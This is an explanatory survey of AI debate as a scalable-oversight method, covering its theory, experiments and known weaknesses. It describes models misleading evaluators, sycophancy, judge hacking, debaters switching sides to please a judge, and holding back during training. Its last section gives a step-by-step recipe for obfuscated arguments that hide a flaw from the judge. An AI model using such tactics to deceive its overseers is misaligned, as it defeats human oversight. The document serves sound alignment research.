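# AI debate as an oversight method: two agents, a judge, and what the judge needs to know

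## The problem debate is meant to solve, and how a debate runs

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check directly. The field that develops such methods is called scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI agents argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, introduced the method.

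### How judgements train a model, and where that goes wrong

Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely by rewarding outputs that a judge approves of. When the judge is human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into one that followed instructions. First, contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter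 model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In a newer version, RLAIF, an AI model makes the judgements instead of humans. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it could become a dominant way to train models on tasks without an answer key, with each generation of model judging the next.

Both techniques reward what the judge approves, so they reliably reward good work only if the judge can recognise it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

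Something like this happened in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists that reward among several likely contributors, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable response.

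It is less clear whether careful, paid evaluators make the same mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long story. After RLHF the model was no more accurate, but in one version of the experiment the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code. They found that the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, and that it gave the reward model none of the story. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the set-ups and did not repeat the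 human evaluation, and they agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it does illustrate what a model learns when its reward model cannot check the answer, which is the situation debate is meant to address.

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what a person can still contribute as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a model can learn these by imitation. When a person can only recognise that a task has been done well (their example is a robot doing a backflip), human feedback is enough. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a system to point them out, but its objections may also be wrong, so somebody has to point out the errors in those, and so on. A debate continues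 this chain of objections until a person can judge which side is right.

### One debate from question to reward

The 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
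5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each agent does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge needs instructions too, and the authors suggest awarding victory to whichever agent "said the most useful true thing".

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, answers "Alaska". The judge can't easily check this answer, because that would mean comparing Alaska with everywhere else. Bob answers "Bali", which leaves two places to compare, and Bali is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed the question from which destination is best to how long a passport takes, which an ordinary person can check.

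The debate ends when one agent resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. A judge who ruled after Bob's opening would have picked Bali without remembering the passport, and one who ruled after Alice's reply would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster passport service.

By design, many relevant considerations never come up, such as Bali's beaches or the mildness of an Alaskan summer. The agents follow a single line of argument, and an agent that switches lines loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This rule would be harsh in a conversation, where people are supposed to learn from each other, but it assumes fully trained agents that already open with their best answer. Explaining how one line of argument can stand in for all the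 others requires theory, and the same paper includes a theorem on how far a limited judge can get this way.

The agents learn through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results, as programs have done in Go and chess. This keeps the opponents evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. In a recent implementation by Kenton and colleagues (2026), a single model receives either Alice's instructions or Bob's, and an AI judge votes eight times on the finished debate. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both rewards update the same model. With a human judge, the reward can follow the judge's stated confidence. In the example Bowman (2023) gives in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75%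 sure of A's answer gives A a small positive reward and B a small negative one. People cannot judge every debate that training requires, so the 2018 proposal trains a reward model to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

### Two uses of a verdict

A person with a hard question can read a debate about it, judge who won, and use the verdict to make a decision now. This use depends on that particular verdict being right.

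The verdict can also serve as a training reward, which was the main purpose of the original proposal. In that case, no debate is needed after training. The user asks a question and takes the model's answer at step 2, hoping that training has taught the model to give answers that would survive a challenge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that a judge who accepts a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward. Consistent errors are the most dangerous, because a model in training will find and exploit them. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

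Most experiments measure only how often the judge is right after reading debates between agents not trained to debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) openly treats this as a stand-in for testing trained debaters. The theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished training.

### Who picks the sides

In the 2018 game, the agents choose their own answers and neither has to lie. Experimenters usually take a question with a known correct answer instead, add a wrong one, and assign each debater a side. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest debater, whatever its motives. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and lets the experimenter count how often the correct answer wins. With human debaters, it also ensures that someone argues for the wrong answer, which most people would not do unprompted.

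An audience member asked Bowman why AI supervision should copy debate rather than peer review, where authors defend what they believe and reviewers look for faults. Bowman answered that peer review relies on people meaning what they say. Nobody can assume that of a language model, so the better analogy is a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

Later designs have given some of the choice back. Kenton and colleagues (2024) introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would give if asked directly, and its opponent has to take the other side. In proposer-critic debate, one agent produces a solution and a critic assesses it without offering a rival. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and both agents can win. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, and separately tried instructing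 it to make the strongest case against any solution. The critic's reward was 1 − *r* under both sets of instructions, so confirming a correct solution worked against its own reward.

In some formats, the debaters write each round simultaneously, while in others one answers the other within the round. The formats tested in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) include interactive debate, in which the judge can question either side.

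### What debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little until one knows how the same judge would have done otherwise. Researchers use several comparisons.

| Comparison | Who argues | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nobody | The question alone, usually with the candidate answers |
| Consultancy | One agent, for an assigned answer that in most studies is wrong half the time | One-sided argument, often with a chance to ask questions |
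| Open consultancy | One agent, for the answer it chooses | The same |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two agents, one for each answer | Each case separately; the experimenter averages the two verdicts |
| Double consultancy | Two agents, one for each answer, neither seeing the other's case | Both cases side by side |

Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added the last two to find out how much rebuttal contributes to debate's benefit. A judge in double consultancy hears both sides, so any further gain from debate must come from the debaters answering each other.

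In ordinary consultancy, a coin flip decides which answer the agent recommends. Michael and colleagues designed it as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF, in which the model is as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth and the judge hears only that model. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that the agent should choose its own answer. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, an agent trained to be convincing will choose the truth even if it would rather deceive. But if the judge cannot tell a good case from a bad one, a deceptive agent could pick the wrong answer every time, whereas a coin flip would leave the judge right half the time.

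One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the coin flip in a reply to Roger's post. If a model left to choose its answer is right 90% of the time, a judge who defers to it scores 90% without supervising anything, and the experiment measures the model's accuracy. Starting from even odds shows how much the judge learned from the arguments.

That seems a sound defence of using consultancy as a measuring tool, but it also limits what we can conclude when debate beats consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Open consultancy is closer to how developers train models today, and comparing debate with direct answering shows whether the judge needed the agents at all.

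### Three gaps between judge and debaters

Debate is for cases where the debaters know or understand more than the judge, and experimenters have to create that difference somehow.

The easiest way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to let them see material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations, but only short ones, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Irving and colleagues had recommended using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better, because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. With this substitute, however, a judge may do better simply because the debaters have revealed the relevant passage. Bowman notes that in a long enough debate they would quote the whole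 story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments.

With an expertise gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but lacks the training to interpret it. Bowman's group built GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions, to study this gap. Specialists in the right subfield can answer the questions, but specialists from other fields do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge AI debates about little-known scientific and technological developments.

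A capability gap exists when the debaters reason better than the judge in general. Experimenters usually create one by pairing a strong model with a weaker judge. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles by itself and the judge could solve 12.5%, though both saw the same puzzle and the same proposed solution. With this kind of gap, showing the judge a missing passage can't settle the question, so the judge has to follow the argument. This is closer to the long-run problem because, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue, people will probably trail advanced AI in many abilities, not only in access to documents. The gaps can also overlap. The debating model in Carro and colleagues' experiments had no hidden text, but it knew more than its human judges about the topics and outscored its AI judges on general benchmarks.

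### Debate without a judge

AI researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote. The aim is a better answer from the group. Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from judged debate because no weaker party has to be convinced. Results from multi-agent debate, good or bad, are not evidence about whether a judge can learn from two opponents. This applies to a 2023 finding, cited by Kenton and colleagues (2024), that on reasoning tasks such discussions did no better than a plain majority vote over the same number of responses. Judged debate can also include voting, but by the judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges read the same debate and vote on who was right.

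## Why an honest debater should win, and how little the judge has to read

A debate can improve on the judge's own opinion only if being right helps a debater to win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater whose only goal is to win still has a reason to tell the truth, because its opponent gains by exposing a falsehood.

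Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. A false answer has a flaw. Somewhere in the case for it there is a specific claim that is also false.
2. The honest debater can find that claim.
3. The judge can see that the claim is false once the dispute has narrowed to it.
4. Training brings both debaters close to best play, so that they refute the lies they can refute and lying stops paying.

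Irving and colleagues give an example about counting prime numbers in which all four hold. In a version with figures filled in, Alice has to say how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). The answer is 82,025, but she says 82,026. She must then split her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, but hers have to add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half where she is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

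The judge has done some addition and one test, and could not have counted the primes alone. Bob had a flaw to find because if the parts add up to a wrong total, at least one part must be wrong. He found it because he knew the true counts. If Alice foresees this, she gives the correct count, 82,025, at the start, and Bob has no winning reply. Doubling the range would add only one more round.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

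To find out which questions such games can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this limit as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

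A judge of this kind can answer the questions in the class P on its own. With evidence from one agent, it can also answer those in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however hard it was to find. For example, a very large Sudoku may take a long time to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check.

Some questions seem to have no short proof. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A list of that player's moves proves little, since each move should depend on the opponent's last one, and a plan covering every possible reply would be astronomically long. This question belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the 2018 theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate of polynomial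 length in which best play by both sides gives the right answer.

The proof is short. Write *H* for the judge's program and *q* for the question.

| Statements before the verdict | What has to hold for "yes" to win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H* accepts *q* | P |
| Alice makes one | There is an *x* such that *H* accepts *q* and *x* | NP |
| Alice makes one, then Bob | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts *q*, *x* and *y* | Σ₂P |
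| They alternate, polynomially many times | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* such that … | PSPACE |

Each statement from Alice adds a "there is", because she needs only one statement that works, and each statement from Bob adds a "for every", because her case has to hold whatever he says. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain of these quantifiers.

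### How one line of play can settle a whole tree

A game of three moves shows how a judge who follows one exchange can learn the answer to a question that depends on all the exchanges that never happened. Alice says the answer is "yes", which here means that she can force the game to end on a true statement. She goes left or right, then Bob does, then Alice again, so there are eight possible endings, each a statement the judge can check.

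| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | Ending if Alice then goes left | Ending if Alice then goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | False | True |
| Left | Right | True | False |
| Right | Left | True | True |
| Right | Right | False | False |

Working backwards, we see that Alice can reach a true ending from any of the first three rows but not from the fourth. She should open by going left, since both of Bob's replies then leave her a true ending, whereas if she goes right, Bob can go right too and win. So the answer is "yes", and a well-played game might go left, right, left. The judge follows the three moves, checks the one statement at the end and finds it true.

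Four of the eight endings are true, so the judge would have learned nothing from checking one at random. This ending is informative because Bob did his best to avoid it. With twenty moves there would be more than a million endings, and the judge would still check only one. The debaters do the rest of the work, since they have to know where every branch leads before they can choose well. A careless move can also produce the wrong verdict. If play goes left, left and Alice then goes left again by mistake, the judge sees a false statement and rules against a true answer.

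Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to suggest that the judge's weakness need not limit what the system can do. The limits could lie instead in the models and in our ability to train them.

### What the second debater adds

By a theorem from 1992, a polynomial-time judge can also verify any claim in PSPACE by asking a single untrusted agent randomly chosen questions. This raises the question of why the agent needs an opponent.

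*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-agent method works only when the whole computation is written out mathematically. Supervising AI involves human judgements, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable, that nobody can write out as a formula. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Unlike the 1992 theorem, the debate theorem still holds when the computation includes questions to an oracle.

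Researchers have also looked for ways to do without the second agent, because they doubt that two models will reliably be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. One agent is enough for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements they rely on are wrong, because the judge can spot-check a few of those judgements. No single-agent method can cover every case, because if a result depends on every one of a thousand human judgements, the judge has to check them all.

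### Checking one step of a long computation

The judge in the three-move game reads four bits, one for each move and one for the ending. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how small this number can be in general. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debate transcript together, under rules that let the honest debater force the right verdict against any opponent. The transcript can be any length because the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

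A computation can be described as a circuit, which is a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Debaters can trace a path back through the circuit from the final gate to an input, taking turns to choose the path, as in the tree above. The judge then reads one bit per layer plus the input, which is a little for a shallow circuit but a lot for a deep one.

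Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it so that each party may question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript. Making such a copy of a language model can be as simple as deleting the earlier messages from its input. In the simplest protocol of this kind, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step.

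Applied to a circuit with *s* gates, where Alice claims that the final output is 0 and Bob that it is 1, the game goes like this:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He picks a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if Alice's own record has a 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named. Numbering *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, so that is what the judge reads.
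4. The judge reads the value Alice gave that gate and the values of its two inputs, which is three more bits, and checks whether a gate of that type would produce that value.

For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits. If the circuit has 2^20 gates, a little over a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

If the output is 0, an honest Alice's record is correct at every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the output is 1, either her record ends in a 1 or it goes wrong somewhere. The inputs to the first wrong gate are still correct, so checking that gate exposes the error.

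Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge's computation. The judge in the 2018 theorem runs a polynomial-time program, which can be written as a circuit with at most *n*^*c* gates for an input of *n* bits and some constant *c*. Alice can write out this computation and Bob can look for a mistake in it. The judge now reads only log₂(*n*^*c*) + 3 bits, or *c* log₂ *n* + 3. This is O(log *n*), meaning that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

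The converse also holds. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can consult fewer than 2^*k* places across all possible debates. If *k* is proportional to log *n*, that number is polynomial, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The questions that a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed advice string of polynomial size supplied for each input length.

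The same counting argument shows that if the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and accepts an error rate of one in three, saves at most about three bits. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is strictly the minimum. The formula gives 43 bits if the judge's program needs *n*² gates and 63 if it needs *n*³, both still tiny next to a million.

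### Bits read and minutes worked

The count of 23 bits doesn't measure how much time a human judge would need. Each of those bits is the value of a gate, and the judge needs only a four-row table to check it. In a debate about a medical trial, the last remaining dispute might be whether the control group was adequate. That verdict is also one bit, but a specialist could need a week to reach it.

The proof also assumes that everyone knows the circuit in advance, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Debates with a human judge don't meet these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and whether debates between real models show this logarithmic scaling. The theorem covers only the number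 of look-ups, so finding out how long each one takes would require experiments with people.

Irving and colleagues had already worried about whether people could understand the small claim at the end. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows neither term may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from three statements that both sides accept. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake. They expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't. They also worry that people could follow each step without understanding the whole argument. In theory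 that does no harm, since a judge who sees only a few statements at a time can still decide everything in PSPACE, but they suspect that real people would judge worse that way.

A judge may also hold a false belief about the point on which the debate ends. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, and a debate that follows only one line of argument may never reach the premise that would change the judge's mind. The theorem does not address this problem, because it takes *H* as the standard of truth.

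### False answers without a false step

The prime-counting game works because a wrong total always has a wrong part, but some false answers have no single step that Bob can show is wrong. This can happen when the question is about the typical outcome of a simulation that includes chance events, such as the spread of an epidemic. Alice can choose the random events so that each step is plausible by itself while the outcome she reports is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues raise this problem. One remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, but they doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game. They leave open what a natural protocol would be.

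Arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence cause similar trouble, because refuting one piece leaves most of the case intact. They suggest that a debater state how confident it is in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. Such a summary works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition. They are unsure whether it works in general, and note that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

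### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, with programs as both debaters and judge. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, chosen at random from the pen strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time. They then made this network the judge and let two debaters, who could see the whole image, choose the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns to reveal three pixels each, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% after a debate.

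Irving and colleagues describe one game in which the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. They explain results like this by saying that an image is likely to contain more convincing evidence for a true claim about it than for a false one.

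The comparison with random pixels is uneven because the network chose among ten digits there and between only two in the debate. To compensate, the experimenters played nine games for each image, one for every false digit, and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine lies succeeded. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. That version is closer to the original task, and the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. So roughly half of the improvement with six pixels, and more than half with four, came from making the liar commit to a particular lie, so that the honest debater knew what it had to rule out.

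A search program with full access to the judge chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. Neither debater was trained, so the experiment tests near-best play but does not show whether training would produce it. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes debate hard, because a pixel cannot be false, nobody has to follow a chain of reasoning, and the debaters' only advantage over the judge is that they can see more.

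The rules may also have handicapped the honest side. Liars did best when they passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing blank background where the 8 would have ink, but the rules only let debaters reveal pixels from the pen strokes.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game among people that came closer to real argument. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and described it to a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In their example, the honest player points out the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. They report that lying was extremely difficult, but they published no figures.

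### When the truth takes too long to tell

All of these games let the honest debater finish its case. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a mathematical model to study what happens when time runs out first. In their model, the world is a long list of features, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate odds and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but makes no allowance for the debaters having chosen which features to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

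The debate reaches the correct answer if that answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as the scale allows. This sort of debate fails on at least three kinds of constructed question.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if ten features are all present. Each is equally likely to be present or absent, and the debate has five rounds. All ten are present. The honest debater reveals five of them, which raises the judge's estimate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32. The opponent says "no", reveals five irrelevant features and wins, even though both sides revealed only true facts.

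On other questions, the verdict keeps changing. For example, the question might be whether the number of features present is odd, with the judge told to expect that most are absent. Each time a debater reveals a feature that is present, the judge confidently changes sides, so the last speaker wins.

A dishonest debater can also stall. It reveals something that looks like a serious problem, and the honest debater has to spend one or more rounds showing that it is harmless. With enough of these false alarms, the dishonest debater can use up all the time.

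Cross-examination handles the odd-or-even question easily. Working out whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s takes a few million gates, so the judge would read about 25 bits. Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model can only reveal raw facts, but Alice in the circuit game commits to the result of every intermediate step, and Bob can attack any one of them. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate and name their absence as a limitation of their model. I think the most useful lesson from comparing the two papers is that a debate format has to make debaters commit to claims that an opponent can test.

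They also find that a debate can, under some conditions, stop early and still come out nearly right. If each piece of evidence is independent of the others, both debaters present their strongest points. The judge's remaining error depends on how much more unpresented evidence one side has than the other. Once the losing side's remaining points are too weak to change the result, the debate can end.

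Their model offers a practical way to check a debate without knowing the correct answer, which is to repeat it with the speaking order reversed. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Experiments usually treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. But a model that believes the wrong answer may argue for it as sincerely as its opponent argues for the right one, and perhaps as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to measure the effect of belief itself. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model stuck to its view. The models then debated one another, arguing both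 for and against their stated views, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had already expressed. Carro and colleagues count this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the support seems weak to me. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that it often had an opinion of its own. Some of the dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, also have an answer that most people would find obvious. If a debater shares the judge's opinion, it will win more often when arguing for what it believes, even if it argues no better.

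However, Carro and colleagues also found that another model, GPT-5-chat, tended to rate arguments against a debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments for it. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for each side, without saying which side the debater believed. A judge who rewarded well-made arguments could therefore end up rewarding the side that the debater did not believe. They suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

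Before some of the debates, the experimenters also let a model choose its side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. This result is awkward for the original proposal, which lets agents choose their own answers in the hope that they will choose the truth. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in almost every pairing of models, which is the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe. These experiments don't show how often debate leads to correct answers, because the questions had no answer key.

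### Whether training reaches best play, and whether anyone can find the flaw

These models had no training in debate, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees that self-play leads to best play. They describe one way training could cycle. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of the opponent's earlier versions may help, but there is no guarantee. It is also unclear whether debaters that play nearly perfectly are nearly honest, since one mistake in the three-move game reversed the verdict.

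A model could also hold back during training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is that the debaters explore properly. If a debater never tries certain strategies, training cannot reward them, and its apparent best play may be far from its actual best.

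Theorists have had the most trouble with the premise that the honest debater can find the flaw. In the circuit game this is easy, because Alice has written out every step and Bob can check them one by one. It is much harder in the prime-counting game, where Bob has to know how many primes there are among half a million numbers before he can say which half is wrong. The 2018 theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always knows. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that for real debaters, finding the faulty part of an argument might take far more computation than producing the argument did. A dishonest debater could then win with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument containing an error that neither side can locate.

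## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument on purpose. They had seen this happen in ordinary-language debates between people.

The debaters argued about physics problems involving, for example, a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. The judges were online workers who had got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but at least one easy physics problem wrong. They could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each debater supported an answer with a few smaller claims, and the opponent objected. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way.

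The researchers had already found remedies for several other tricks, but they found none for obfuscated arguments. Liars made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let an opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had read the debate only up to that statement. Liars also overstated their confidence. If the right probability for a claim is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% looks better 98% of the time, so the researchers replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes the rare failures.

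### How to build an obfuscated argument

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether a planned dam will survive a severe flood. Both know from a simulation they trust that it will not, but Alice argues that it will. Her case consists of 1,000 statements about the soil, the concrete, the rainfall and the gates, and her conclusion follows only if all of them are true. One statement overstates the strength of a layer of clay, and the other 999 are true. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which one is wrong.

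The simulation predicts that the dam will fail, but it doesn't show Bob where Alice's argument goes wrong. If the judge asks him about any single statement in her argument, he must honestly answer that it is 99.9% likely to be true. He can bring up the simulation, but the judge cannot check it, and Alice can reply that it must also contain an error somewhere.

Alice can construct such an argument deliberately, using a recipe in formal logic from Barnes and Christiano. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has an even chance of being true. She then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Together these imply F, which is false, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false. If A is false, the first assertion is the false one, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. Bob doesn't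 know whether A is true, so he doesn't know which assertion to attack.

Alice can keep splitting each assertion in the same way, using new statements, for as many rounds as she likes. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debater picks a subclaim that an honest debater might make. It should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After many such choices, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to make the rest of her case easy.

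### Why the judge can't rely on spot checks

Suppose the judge can check any single statement about the dam without error, and checks some at random. Before checking, the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error.

| Statements checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding the error, if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound, if every check comes out clean |
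|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90% | 90.9% |

A debate that follows a single line of argument ends on one statement. If Bob has to guess which statement to challenge, he exposes Alice one time in a thousand, so in training she would learn that this kind of lie works 99.9% of the time. The judge could check most of the statements, but then the debate would save hardly any work. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with that much time could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and run a checker over them.

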